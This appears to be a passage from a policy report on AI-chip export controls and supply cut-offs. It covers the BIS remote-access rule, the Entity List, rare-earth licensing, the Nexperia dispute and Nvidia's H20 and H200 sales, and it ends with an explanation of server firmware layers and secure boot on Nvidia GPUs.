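TSMC may have trouble with the first step, because a customer can lie about what a chip is for. In its *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), BIS therefore requires foundries and packaging firms to make their own checks. They must presume that an advanced logic chip is a controlled data-centre chip unless they have grounds to think otherwise. One accepted ground was a transistor count below 30 billion, which a foundry or packager can estimate for itself. The November rule gives designers in countries that need a licence fewer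 ways to overcome the presumption. TechSpot expects this to make it harder for Chinese chip designers to work with TSMC (*US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware*).

TSMC obeys American law largely because it needs American machines, spare parts and customers. The Chinese foundry SMIC also has American machines, so American law can formally apply to its chips. But SMIC has much less reason to comply, because the United States already restricts its supplies and Beijing wants it to produce.

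### The Entity List and promises about end use

BIS also restricts particular companies through its Entity List. Nobody may supply a listed firm with goods, software or technology subject to US export rules without a BIS licence. Some entries carry a footnote that applies another version of the foreign direct product rule. In October 2023, for instance, BIS added 13 Chinese entities involved in developing advanced chips and marked their entries with "footnote 4". According to the National Law Review, this footnote restricts shipments to a listed firm and any other deal to which the firm is a party. In December 2024 BIS added 140 more entities and announced two further foreign direct product rules on the same day, according to Squire Patton Boggs' *The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) Issues Concurrent Rules*. Some of the 140 were in Japan, South Korea and Singapore.

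An Entity List entry can have effects well beyond its legal terms. On 23 November 2026 BIS filed a rule adding seven companies in Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand to the list because of the risk that they would divert AI hardware. One was Speedmatrix, the Malaysian subsidiary of the Singapore cloud company Megaspeed. The next day Malaysia's trade ministry said it would have every data-centre operator in the country notified (Faisal, 2026, *Malaysia Tells Data Centres to Shun Seven US-Blacklisted Firms*). It advised operators not to host the seven companies, lease them space or provide them with services (CNA, 2026, *Malaysia advises data centres to cut links with US blacklisted firms*). A listing mainly restricts supplies, so this advice could affect the companies' existing machines more than the listing does.

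Before a sale, BIS or the exporter can require an end-use undertaking, in which the buyer states who will use the chips and promises not to pass them on or use them for military purposes. Some undertakings also cover use of the chips' computing power. Under the terms on which BIS has considered Nvidia H200 sales to China since January 2026, the recipient must screen its customers and prevent unauthorised remote access, according to the Federal Register.

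American officials can check such a promise only if the host country lets them in. Under a 2004 understanding, they arrange visits in China through the Chinese commerce ministry. BIS has tried to deter refusals. Since October 2022, its policy has been to put a company on its Unverified List if the host government blocks a check for 60 days, and to start moving the company to the Entity List after another 60 days. The threat works on a buyer that wants more American technology, but it can't show officials where the chips have gone.

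### The Gulf agreements

Agreements with the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia attach conditions to very large projects. When the United States and the UAE announced a five-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi in May 2025, the UAE promised to align its security rules with American ones and to prevent the diversion of American technology. It also agreed to build or finance data centres in the United States at least as large as those in the UAE. The US Commerce Department said that American companies would operate the Emirati data centres.

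Microsoft's $1.5 billion investment in the Emirati AI company G42 in 2024 had already set a private precedent. It came with a security assurance agreement that the US and Emirati governments supported, and G42 had promised to remove Chinese equipment.

In November 2025 the Commerce Department authorised G42 and the Saudi state-backed company Humain each to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips, on condition that they met security and reporting requirements. The department has not published the detailed terms. Reuters had earlier reported a preliminary plan to let the UAE import as many as 500,000 advanced chips a year, so G42's authorisation amounted to about 7% of one year's supply under that plan. Selling in instalments lets Washington respond to a breach without relying on a court or a remote switch. If G42 broke its promises, it would keep the chips it had, but Washington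 could withhold the much larger number it was expecting.

### The remote-access rule

A Chinese company that couldn't legally buy Nvidia's best chips could still rent them abroad. BIS had advised in 2009 that providing computing power through the cloud was not an export, and confirmed this in 2014, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), by the law firm Wiley. Megaspeed built data centres across Southeast Asia with billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips and sold the capacity to Chinese technology companies.

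The rule of 19 November 2026 closed much of this gap. It attaches the licence requirement to the chip, so BIS didn't have to declare that renting out computing power is an export. An exporter needs a licence if it knows that the data centre will provide "significant" computing power to a company that has its headquarters, or its ultimate parent's headquarters, in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo. Those countries include China, which here covers Hong Kong. In US export law, knowledge includes awareness of a high probability, so an exporter can't protect itself by avoiding questions.

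"Significant" means more than 12 million TPP in total. An Nvidia H100 or H200 has a TPP of about 15,800 and a B200, of the newer Blackwell generation, about 36,000. The threshold is therefore

12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 H100s or H200s, or

12,000,000 ÷ 36,000 ≈ 333 B200s.

Companies train leading models on tens of thousands of GPUs, far more than the limit. That limit is still high enough for a start-up or a university group, and for running smaller models.

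The limit applies to each data centre, or to a group of "linked" ones that share resources and balance work as a single unit. As the rule is written, a Chinese customer could rent 700 H200s at each of several unconnected sites without triggering it. That would be awkward for training a single model but would work well for serving finished models to users. Morrison Foerster expect the threshold and the aggregation method to be key issues in the public comments, which are open until 19 January 2027.

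The rule has several consequences for cloud providers:

- They must find out who owns or controls their customers, directly or indirectly, and exporters and foundries must make similar checks.
- They need to track how much computing power goes to customers from the restricted countries, across all linked sites.
- An operator that bought its chips for other customers must get a licence before it provides a restricted customer with more than the threshold. This applies even if it had no part in the original export.
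- An operator that was already serving such customers has 90 days from 19 November, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. If it continues without one, it will "face future export restrictions".

BIS will judge applications case by case. It exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that online shops and social networks use to choose what people see, because it does not regard them as the same kind of security threat.

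A separate part of the rule requires a licence for any shipment of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, no matter who will rent them, because BIS sees a high risk of diversion there. Companies with an American headquarters or parent company are exempt if the exporter meets reporting requirements. An American cloud company can therefore expand in Malaysia more easily than a Malaysian one. Richard Rudometkin of International Computer Concepts, an Illinois server company with a hub in Malaysia, said that honest customers who had already passed screening now faced additional compliance requirements (Martin, 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*).

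The rule has weaker legal and political support than its detail suggests. Morrison Foerster says some of the rule's claims about the legal status of earlier data-centre deployments are contestable. BIS said in its press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), that the Treasury and the National Security Council directed and wrote the rule. Chris McGuire, a former official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, told the *Wall Street Journal* that this was unprecedented and showed that Commerce had resisted to the end.

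An agency can also drop its own rules. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have created a worldwide licensing system, but BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule. BIS formally repealed it only in the new rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which states that BIS never enforced the old one. Nvidia has asked Congress to put the remote-access controls into statute, which would settle much of the doubt.

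### The AI Overwatch Act and the MATCH Act

Congress may do so in the National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal 2027, the annual defence bill. The House passed its own version on 22 July 2026, and the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) published the negotiated text on 8 December. Neither chamber had voted on that text by then, but Shepardson and Freifeld (2026), in *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions*, reported that the House could vote within days. The Senate would then have to pass it and the President sign it. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century, so measures in the final text have a good chance of becoming law.

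The AI Overwatch Act would bar sales of Blackwell-class chips to China and other countries of concern for at least 18 months. It would also give Congress 30 days to block a licence for other advanced chips, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026). That power may be limited, because under the Supreme Court's decision in *INS v. Chadha* (1983), Congress can't overturn an executive decision by its own vote alone. It would have to pass a law, which a president who favoured the sale could veto. The 18-month ban wouldn't depend on a further vote. McGuire says the defence bill would also make the Commerce Department require licences for remote access.

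The MATCH Act would restrict sales and servicing of ASML's and Tokyo Electron's chipmaking equipment in China, and would give allied governments 150 days to align their own controls. A softened version is in the defence text, although TechInsights had suggested that Congress might quietly drop the bill. Faisal reports that ASML would need American permission to service restricted machines in China, whereas an earlier draft would have banned the work outright. According to McGuire, the bill would still prohibit the use of American technology in several critical tools that suppliers may currently export to China. If the Netherlands and Japan did not cooperate, Washington would rely on the American parts in their companies' machines.

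A third measure in the package, the Chip Security Act, concerns tracking chips after export.

### China's conditions

China has similar legal powers under its 2020 Export Control Law and its dual-use goods regulations, which took effect in December 2024. In April 2025 its commerce ministry began requiring licences to export seven medium and heavy rare earths and magnets made from them. Applicants must say who will use the material and for what, which gives the ministry a detailed picture of foreign supply chains.

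In October 2025 the ministry announced a counterpart to the foreign direct product rule. A company outside China would have needed a Chinese licence to export certain goods if listed Chinese rare earths made up at least 0.1% of their value, so a dollar's worth could be enough to bring a $1,000 component under the rule. The rule also covered goods made abroad with Chinese rare-earth technology. The ministry planned to review applications case by case if the materials were for making logic chips at 14 nanometres or below, or for AI research with potential military uses. In November 2025, after a meeting between Presidents Trump and Xi, China suspended the October measures until 10 November 2026. The suspension did not cover the April licensing requirement.

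China also sets conditions on the use of foreign chips within its own borders. In 2023, after a security review, its internet regulator told operators of critical infrastructure to stop buying from Micron. In November 2025 Reuters reported that officials had ordered new state-funded data centres to use only Chinese AI chips, and that projects less than 30% complete had to remove foreign ones.

Some Chinese conditions conflict directly with American ones. When China approved Nvidia's purchase of the networking company Mellanox in 2020, it required Nvidia to keep supplying GPUs and networking equipment to Chinese customers on fair terms. In September 2025, China's competition regulator announced a preliminary finding that Nvidia had violated antimonopoly law. Nvidia can't supply chips that Washington forbids it to export, so obeying one government may expose it to penalties from the other.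 China's Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law also allows Chinese companies to sue those who help carry out discriminatory foreign measures against them. Beijing has criticised the American defence bill too, and its embassy called for Washington to stop "blocking and hobbling Chinese companies" (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*).

### Which conditions work without the bound party's cooperation?

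Few of these conditions are enforced automatically. Time-limited licences for chip-design (EDA) software come closest, because the software stops opening on a date the customer agreed to in advance. Nvidia's virtual GPU licences work similarly, but they matter little for AI training.

Conditions on future supply can also bind a buyer who doesn't want to comply, as long as another company is willing to enforce them. The Singaporean designer in the earlier example can't make TSMC ship its chip without a licence. China can stop rare earths at its own border, but its 0.1% rule would have depended on foreign manufacturers to trace and declare tiny quantities of them.

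Enforcement is weakest for conditions on how buyers use chips they already have. The operator knows who is renting its GPUs but BIS usually doesn't, so the remote-access rule is likely to work best on large cloud companies that expect to buy more chips, and worst on a shell company set up to make one purchase. Arm and Nvidia have a similar problem enforcing their licences, although they can at least sue in countries where the licensee has assets. None of the legal conditions in the table below would by itself switch off an installed chip.

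| Condition | Holder | Party bound | Trigger | Remedy | Who can waive it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Architecture licence | Arm | Chip designer | Transfer without consent, or another serious breach | Termination, damages, court orders | Arm |
| EDA licence | Synopsys, Cadence, Siemens EDA | Chip designer | Expiry or breach | Tools stop opening | The vendor, with a BIS licence where export rules require one |
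| CUDA licence | Nvidia | Developers and operators | Breach, a lawsuit over the software, or Nvidia's withdrawal from a country | Loss of the right to use the software | Nvidia |
| Resale ban | Seller | First buyer | Unauthorised resale | Damages, refusal of further sales | Seller |
| Service contract | Equipment vendor | Operator | Expiry or breach | No repairs, parts or, with some vendors, firmware | Vendor |
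| Foreign direct product rule | BIS | Foundries, packagers and later sellers | Unlicensed shipment to a restricted place or user | Fines, prosecution, loss of American supplies | BIS, by licence |
| Entity List | BIS and other US agencies | Anyone supplying a listed firm | Supply without a licence | Fines, prosecution, listing of the supplier | BIS, by licence; the agencies, by delisting |
| End-use undertaking | BIS or the exporter | Buyer | False statement, diversion or a blocked inspection | Loss of licences, listing | BIS for licence terms; the exporter for its own |
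| Gulf chip licences | US Commerce Department | G42, Humain and their suppliers | Failure to meet security or reporting terms | Loss of current or future licences | Commerce Department |
| Remote-access rule | BIS | Exporters, and owners and operators of data centres abroad | More than 12 million TPP for companies from restricted countries | Fines, prosecution, future export restrictions | BIS, by licence |
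| AI Overwatch Act (not yet law) | Congress and the Commerce Department | Chip exporters | Sale of Blackwell-class chips to China | Penalties under export law | Congress, by new legislation |
| MATCH Act (not yet law) | Commerce Department | Makers of chip equipment, including foreign firms | Restricted sale, or servicing without permission | Penalties under export law, loss of American technology | Commerce Department for servicing; Congress for the bans |
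| Rare-earth licence | China's commerce ministry | Exporters and their customers | Export without a licence, or a breach of the declared use | Refusal of supply, fines | The ministry |
| Mellanox merger terms | China's competition regulator | Nvidia | Failure to supply on fair terms | Fines, further orders | The regulator |

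## What happened when governments cut off chips, tools or materials?

In most of the five cases below, the government that cut off supplies of chips or materials partly backed down within months.

### Chip-design software

In late May 2025 the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) told the three main vendors of chip-design software, Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens, that they needed a licence to supply China. It used "is informed" letters, which bind only the companies that receive them and take effect without a published rule. The US and China had agreed a tariff truce earlier that month, and US officials complained that China was still holding back rare earths.

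Synopsys withdrew its financial forecasts and, according to Reuters, told its staff in China to stop sales and take no new orders. Chinese customers lost support, but most could keep designing chips because their software licences had not expired. BIS sent Cadence its letter on 23 May and withdrew the requirement 40 days later, on 2 July. If software licences last two or three years and expire evenly over time, only about one in twenty would have expired in those 40 days.

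The cutoff hurt the vendors sooner than it hurt their customers. China provided about 16% of Synopsys's revenue and 12% of Cadence's in 2024. In September 2025 Synopsys said the restrictions had disrupted new design projects in China, and its shares fell by more than a third in a day. Synopsys also blamed trouble at a large foundry customer and its own product decisions, so the restrictions explain only part of that fall. During the cutoff, Synopsys still needed China's approval for its $35 billion purchase of the engineering-software company Ansys. China's competition regulator approved the deal on 14 July 2025, twelve days after BIS lifted the restrictions.

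BIS backed down as part of a deal reached at talks in London in June, in which the United States agreed to lift several recent restrictions and China agreed to speed up its rare-earth licences.

### Gallium and rare earths

China had been tightening its mineral controls for two years by then. It began requiring export licences for gallium and germanium on 1 August 2023, and its customs data showed no exports of either metal that month. On 3 December 2024, the day after the United States added 140 entities to its Entity List, China banned sales of gallium, germanium and antimony to American buyers.

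Some of the metal still got through. Reuters found that the United States imported 3,834 tonnes of antimony oxides from Thailand and Mexico between December 2024 and April 2025, roughly as much as in the previous three years combined. Neither country mines much antimony, so a good deal of it probably came from China.

The export licences that China required for rare earths from April 2025 did more damage. China's exports of rare-earth magnets fell to 1,238 tonnes in May, about three-quarters less than a year earlier. Ford stopped making its Explorer in Chicago for a week that month, and Suzuki halted production of its Swift in Japan. Exports rose to 3,188 tonnes in June, after the London talks, and passed 6,000 tonnes in August. Chinese officials could restrict supply without banning the magnets by processing applications slowly, which also let them choose how much pressure to apply and to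 whom.

The United States responded with money as well as concessions. In July 2025 the Pentagon agreed to buy $400 million of shares in MP Materials, which runs the main American rare-earth mine, and guaranteed it a minimum price for ten years.

In return for China's suspension of its October 2025 controls, Washington suspended for a year a new rule that extended Entity List restrictions to companies at least half owned by listed firms. The various Chinese measures now stand as follows:

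- **Rare-earth controls of October 2025:** On 9 November 2026 China extended the suspension by two months, to 10 January 2027. Business Standard's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January 10* (2026) links the extension to negotiations on a broader trade deal.
- **Rare-earth licences of April 2025:** These remain in force, including for the dysprosium and terbium used in high-performance magnets, according to Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026).
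- **Ban on gallium, germanium and antimony sales to the United States:** China has suspended it until 27 January 2027. A ban on sales to American military users stays in place, as the state-run newspaper reports in Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026).

When a government suspends an export restriction for only a short time, buyers still face the threat of being cut off. An American manufacturer can buy gallium today but can't count on being able to buy it in February, so it has good reason to stockpile it and look for another supplier.

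### Nexperia

Nexperia, a Dutch company with a Chinese owner, makes simple chips such as diodes and transistors, which cost a few cents each. A car contains hundreds of them. They aren't AI chips, but the case matters here because two governments each controlled half of one production line. Nexperia made most of its wafers in Germany and Britain and packaged about 70% of its chips in China.

On 30 September 2025 the Dutch economy minister invoked the Goods Availability Act, a 1952 law that no minister had used before, because he feared that Nexperia's chief executive, Zhang Xuezheng, was moving technology and production to China. The order let the minister block or reverse company decisions. Within days, a specialist chamber of the Amsterdam appeal court suspended Zhang and put Wingtech's shares in Nexperia under outside management. Zhang had founded Wingtech, Nexperia's parent company, which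 had been on the American Entity List since December 2024. Court papers later showed that American officials had told the Dutch in June that Nexperia would probably have to replace Zhang to win an exemption from the list's restrictions.

China's commerce ministry barred Nexperia's Chinese plants from exporting on 4 October. Honda stopped its plant in Celaya, Mexico, on 28 October and cut production in the United States and Canada. It estimated that the disruption would reduce its annual operating profit by about 150 billion yen, or roughly $1 billion. Other companies make similar chips, but carmakers held only a few weeks' stock and had to test each replacement before using it.

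Beijing began to exempt civilian customers in early November, and the Dutch minister suspended his order on 19 November, but the company remained split. Its Dutch management had stopped sending wafers to the Chinese plant in late October, saying that the plant no longer followed instructions or paid for the wafers.

The dispute then moved to the courts, and a Dutch ruling limits Wingtech's control over Nexperia's foreign operations. Global Times' *China's Wingtech posts H1 loss amid Dutch restrictions on Nexperia* (2026) reports that Wingtech's revenue fell by 94% in the first half of 2026, to 1.5 billion yuan. That drop is much larger than the effect of the wafer stoppage alone, because it also reflects the ruling and Wingtech's sale of its electronics-assembly business, which used to bring in most of its revenue.

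Wingtech is seeking 8 billion yuan (over $1 billion) in damages from Nexperia and others, alleging that they helped carry out "discriminatory restrictive measures" (Zhang, 2026, *Wingtech seeks over $1b in damages from Dutch chipmaker Nexperia*). A court in Dongguan, where Nexperia has its Chinese plant, has frozen about 2.1 billion yuan of assets, including Nexperia's stakes in four Chinese subsidiaries, according to Global Times (2026, *Chinese court freezes Nexperia-linked assets*). Nexperia said the freeze would not affect daily operations (Tom's Hardware, *Chinese court freezes $318 million in Nexperia assets*).

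On 11 November 2026 the Amsterdam court ordered Wingtech to withdraw some of its Chinese claims, with penalties of up to €300 million if it refuses. Wingtech says it will appeal and that the order has no force in China (Global Times' *Wingtech to appeal Dutch court's provisional ruling on Nexperia dispute* (2026)). The officials the Dutch court appointed to oversee Nexperia are now asking investors whether they would buy a stake. The officials deny planning to divide the company, but Wingtech says they proposed separating the Chinese operations (Evertiq's *Nexperia officials to sound out investors* (2026)).

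### Nvidia's H20 and H200

Nvidia designed the H20 for China, keeping its performance within the American limits of the time. In April 2025 the US government told the company that the chip needed a licence, and Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge for stock and orders it could no longer use. The government relented in July. In August, Nvidia and AMD agreed to give it 15% of their revenue from the H20 and AMD's equivalent, the MI308.

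President Trump then allowed Nvidia to sell the much more powerful H200 to approved Chinese customers in exchange for a 25% share of the sales. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told members of Congress on 1 December 2026 that Trump had opened at 50%, Huang had proposed 15%, and Trump had decided on 25% (Cameron, 2026, *Trump initially demanded 50% of Nvidia's China chip sales, CEO says*).

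The government collects this share through a tariff. TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, and the chips pass through the United States, where Nvidia pays 25%, on their way to China. They take this route because the US Constitution forbids taxes on exports and the export-control statute forbids charging for licence applications. The earlier 15% deal had no such route. That 15% apparently never reached the Treasury, since Huang testified that Nvidia had never before paid the government a fee or a share of revenue, according to BigGo Finance's *Nvidia Discloses That Revenue-Sharing Demand for China Chips Once Reached 50%* (2026).

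By then American permission was no longer enough to secure sales in China. In August 2025 Chinese officials had pressed companies to justify buying the H20 instead of Chinese chips, and had accused Nvidia of building a backdoor into it. Nvidia sold only about $50 million of H20s in the following quarter. Beijing at first blocked the H200 too. In August 2026 it began issuing import licences case by case, but each company had to keep most of its allowance, thought to be up to 100,000 chips, outside the mainland (James 2026, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*).

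Chip deliveries to China fell far short of what the US had approved. Nvidia and AMD had asked to sell 3.4 million AI chips to China, and BIS had approved more than 879,000, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026). Nearly 580,000 of those were H200s. In the quarter to 25 October 2026, Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed H200-generation chips to China, about 2% of its data-centre revenue. The government would have received about $600 million if its 25% share applied to the full price.

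On 17 November Nvidia said it had stopped these shipments and gave no reason (AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026)). The report, from Reuters, also says about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong for Beijing's approval. That number is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's accounts. Even at $20,000 each, the chips would be worth $12 billion, five times what Nvidia reported selling in the quarter, so either most of them were unsold or the count is too high.

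### The chips TSMC made for Huawei

TSMC stopped supplying the Chinese technology company Huawei in September 2020, when American rules required it to. But in October 2024, the research firm TechInsights took apart one of Huawei's Ascend 910B AI chips and found a die that TSMC had made.

TSMC traced the design to Sophgo, a Chinese chip company linked to Bitmain, which makes bitcoin-mining machines, and stopped supplying it. Sophgo denied having any business with Huawei. BIS told TSMC to halt shipments of advanced AI chips to Chinese customers from 11 November 2024. Two months later, it put Sophgo on the Entity List and issued the rule that makes foundries check their customers. Reuters reported in April 2025 that the American investigation could cost TSMC $1 billion or more in penalties.

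The quantities were large. Government officials told the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, that TSMC had made more than two million of the dies and that Huawei had them all. Huawei's next chip, the 910C, uses two dies, and the think tank put the share that survived packaging at about 75%. On those figures Huawei could make

2,000,000 ÷ 2 × 0.75 = 750,000 chips,

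provided it also had enough high-bandwidth memory. A 910C has a TPP of roughly 12,800, against 15,800 for an H200. So 750,000 of them would have about the same raw computing power on paper as all the H200s that Washington later licensed for China.

TSMC could have refused this work and had strong legal reasons to do so, but it didn't know who the real customer was. It could have recognised a large AI processor from the layout, but design files don't name the company that will end up with the chip. An outside laboratory identified the customer after the dies had left the factory.

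### Comparing the cut-offs

| Case | Speed | Cost to the side that acted | Retaliation | Workarounds | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EDA software | Sales stopped within days; little effect on design in 40 days | Lost sales and support contracts | Possible delay to the Ansys purchase | Unexpired licences | US withdrew the requirement |
| Gallium and rare earths | Magnet exports down by three-quarters in the second month | Lost exports; new foreign competitors | Restrictions on EDA software and other goods | Shipments through third countries | Partly suspended until January 2027 |
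| Nexperia | First car plant stopped 24 days after China's export block | Lost production at carmakers; a divided company | China's export block, then lawsuits | Substitute parts, exemptions | Dutch order suspended; court measures in force |
| H20 and H200 | Immediate | $4.5 billion charge; loss of most of the Chinese market | Pressure on Chinese firms not to buy | Chinese chips, rented foreign computing power | Sales licensed, then stopped |
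| TSMC and Huawei | Direct supply stopped in 2020; diversion found in 2024 | Lost customers; possible penalty for TSMC | None directly linked to the discovery | Orders through another company | Stricter checks on foundry customers |

How quickly a cutoff disrupted buyers depended much more on their stocks than on how hard the product was to replace. Forty days without new licences for EDA software barely affected Chinese designers, even though it is among the hardest items in the chain to replace. Honda ran short of diodes, which are among the easiest to replace, in under four weeks.

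The companies that lost money from a cut-off had often played no part in the decision. American EDA vendors, Nvidia and Honda all lost money because of decisions that governments made for security or bargaining, and Honda had no part in the dispute. Such companies then lobby for a settlement, which helps explain why the cut-offs were so short.

### Do cut-offs work because substitutes take years?

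Huawei provides the best evidence that Chinese companies still want the chips they were cut off from. Four years after losing access to TSMC, it still had a use for millions of TSMC dies, even though SMIC could by then make 7-nanometre chips. A Reuters review of more than 150 procurement notices and other documents also found Chinese computing projects worth over 23 billion yuan ($3.2 billion) built around restricted Nvidia processors (*Jensen Huang exit and US scrutiny imperil $3 billion in Chinese AI* (2026)). That total includes buildings, power systems and projects that are only planned, so it is a better measure of demand than of chips in use.

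Rare earths also fit this pattern, and that cutoff achieved a political aim as well, because Washington gave up its EDA restrictions in return for faster licences. Nexperia fits less well, because its chips can be replaced in months rather than years. The Dutch minister had acted to protect Europe's chip supply, but China blocked exports and the immediate result was a shortage. Carmakers couldn't wait even months for replacements, so the minister backed down.

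A target may also refuse to give in even when its substitutes are slow to arrive. Chinese companies wanted H200s, but Beijing kept most of the chips out. It seems to have accepted a shortage of computing power in order to build up its own chip industry.

### Does each use weaken the next?

China's treatment of the H20 and H200 is the strongest evidence for this view. The United States can't gain much by threatening to withhold a chip that the Chinese government won't let in. Nvidia's Jensen Huang told Congress that the Chinese market the company had left behind was worth about $100 billion a year. The Pentagon's investment in MP Materials is a similar American reaction.

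But American controls are only one possible cause of China's push for its own chips. China set up its national chip investment fund in 2014 and announced its "Made in China 2025" plan a year later, well before the 2022 controls. Beijing may also have held back H200 approvals to improve its position in trade talks, or because it believed its own security warnings. Nobody knows how much China would have spent on chips without the controls, so their effect can't be isolated.

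China's mineral controls are, so far, evidence against the claim that repeating a threat weakens it. China used or threatened controls in 2023, in 2024 and twice in 2025, and the last threat led the United States to suspend a rule. But each round was broader than the one before, so the later ones might have succeeded because of their wider scope even if buyers had become better prepared. It may also be too early to judge, because if a new mine takes nine years, a supplier that set out to replace China in 2023 would not produce anything until about 2032.

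The EDA cutoff was too short to show much about how well Chinese tools could replace American ones. Shares in Chinese EDA companies jumped when the news broke, but that reflected only what investors expected, and Chinese designers regained access to the American tools in July. The cutoff's value as a bargaining tool is just as hard to measure, because Washington lifted it together with restrictions on jet engines and ethane in exchange for a single Chinese promise on rare earths.

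## Who can change an AI server after it has been delivered?

No government switched off equipment that was already running in any of those five cases. Doing so would require a way to reach the equipment and a way to make it accept a change. With AI servers, usually no single party has both, because the chip vendor has the signing keys and the operator has the machine.

### The layers of an eight-GPU server

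Nvidia's DGX B200 is a convenient example because Nvidia sells the complete machine and publishes instructions for updating it. One of its trays holds the CPUs, and another holds eight Blackwell GPUs and the switches that connect them.

Each GPU contains a small security processor that starts as soon as the power comes on. It takes its first instructions from read-only memory inside the chip, according to the Linux kernel documentation's *FSP (Foundation Security Processor) and Secure Boot*. The factory also burns permanent values into tiny fuses, including a secret key unique to each GPU. Nobody, including Nvidia, can rewrite the boot code, so a mistake in it can't be corrected on that chip.

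The GPU's firmware sets up the chip and manages its memory and other resources. Part of it is stored on the board, and the rest comes with the driver, the software on the main processor that sends work to the GPU. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2025) traced this process on an eight-GPU server with the older H100 chip and found that the driver passes the firmware to the GPU during startup. An operator that installs a new driver may therefore also be changing the GPU's firmware. Operators can read and modify the part of the driver whose source code Nvidia has published, but most of the software inside the GPU remains closed.

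The motherboard also has a management controller, a small separate computer with its own memory and network connection. A technician who logs in to it remotely can see the server's screen, turn the power on or off and update firmware, including the GPUs'. *Confidential Compute on NVIDIA Hopper H100*, an Nvidia white paper (Nertney, 2023), warns that this access could be catastrophic in the wrong hands.

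The network cards have their own firmware, which Nvidia lists separately in its release notes. The power supplies and solid-state drives also have firmware.

When the operating system starts, the motherboard checks the operating system's signature against stored certificates. Server makers usually preload certificates for publishers such as Canonical, Red Hat and Microsoft. A "platform key" controls changes to the stored certificates, and on the DGX B200 it belongs to Nvidia. In July 2026 Nvidia used it to approve a new Microsoft key, according to Nvidia's *DGX B200 System Firmware Update Guide Version 26.07.1*.

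If a cloud company owns the server, the company's control software runs above all this. It creates virtual machines for customers and assigns GPUs to them.

| Layer | Who signs a change | Who installs it | Network connection for the change | What a change could do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boot code and fuses | Nobody | Nobody, after manufacture (some chips can burn further fuses later) | None | Nobody can change the code, so any flaw is permanent |
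| GPU firmware | Nvidia | Operator | Optional | Stop or slow the GPU, misreport its state, corrupt results |
| Driver | Nvidia, or an operator that builds its own version | Operator, or a customer renting the machine | Optional | Block work from reaching the GPU, load other signed firmware, read or alter data |
| Management controller | Server maker (Nvidia for a DGX) | Operator | Optional | Cut the power, change settings, install other firmware |
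| Network cards | Card maker (Nvidia in this server) | Operator | Optional | Break links between servers, copy or drop traffic |
| Operating system | Its publisher | Operator or customer | Optional | Read or alter programs and data that have no separate protection |
| Cloud control software | Cloud operator | Cloud operator | The operator's internal network | Withdraw GPUs, disconnect or shut down a customer's machines |

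None of these layers needs a connection to Nvidia to run. Nvidia's *DGX B200 Firmware Update Guide* describes how the operator downloads the packages from a support portal and installs them from the server's operating system or through the management controller. An isolated data centre could bring in the same files on a disk.

The procedure is also hard to overlook. Updating from the March 2026 release to the July release takes about 85 minutes for the motherboard tray (69 if the operator updates several parts at once) and another 11 for the GPU tray. Most of the changes take effect only after a restart, and for some parts the operator has to disconnect every power supply.

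Some changes need no new firmware. The GPU's security processor accepts commands that change settings, such as those for memory error correction and the links between GPUs, and it can save the new values for later starts. Someone with the right access could therefore disrupt a server without Nvidia's signature.

Servers from other makers add one more company to the chain. According to its *PowerEdge* support pages, Dell repackages Nvidia's GPU-board firmware for its own servers, and operators install it through Dell's management controller.

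### How secure boot works

Secure boot stops a chip from running firmware that its vendor has not approved. On Nvidia's Hopper and Blackwell GPUs it works as follows.

1. **Hash.** Nvidia runs the finished firmware through a formula that reduces it to a 384-bit number, the hash. Changing a single bit of the firmware produces a completely different hash.
2. **Signature.** Nvidia combines the hash with its private signing key to produce a second number, the signature, and ships it with the firmware.
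3. **Check.** The GPU's security processor computes the hash again. It uses Nvidia's public key to recover the original hash from the signature, and runs the firmware only if the two match.
4. **Handover.** The firmware that has just passed the check then checks and loads the main GPU firmware in the same way.

The signatures use the RSA method, which a toy example with very small numbers can illustrate. Suppose the public key is the pair (33, 3), the private key is 7, and the firmware's hash is 4. The vendor computes the signature:

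4⁷ mod 33 = 16,

where "mod 33" means the remainder after division by 33. The chip then checks it with the public key:

16³ mod 33 = 4.

This matches the hash, so the firmware runs. If someone alters the firmware and its hash becomes 5, the old signature still gives 4 and the check fails. A forger would need the number 14, because 14³ mod 33 = 5. With numbers this small, anyone could find 14 by trying every number from 0 to 32. In Nvidia's keys, the number in place of 33 has 3,072 bits, or more than 900 decimal digits. No known method could find a valid signature for a key that size in a practical amount of time without the private key.

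The public key arrives in the same message as the firmware, so a forger could try to sign their own firmware and include the matching public key. Chips usually prevent this by storing a hash of the vendor's public key in read-only memory or fuses and rejecting any key that doesn't match it. On some boards, a separate security chip also checks the GPU's security processor before it starts.

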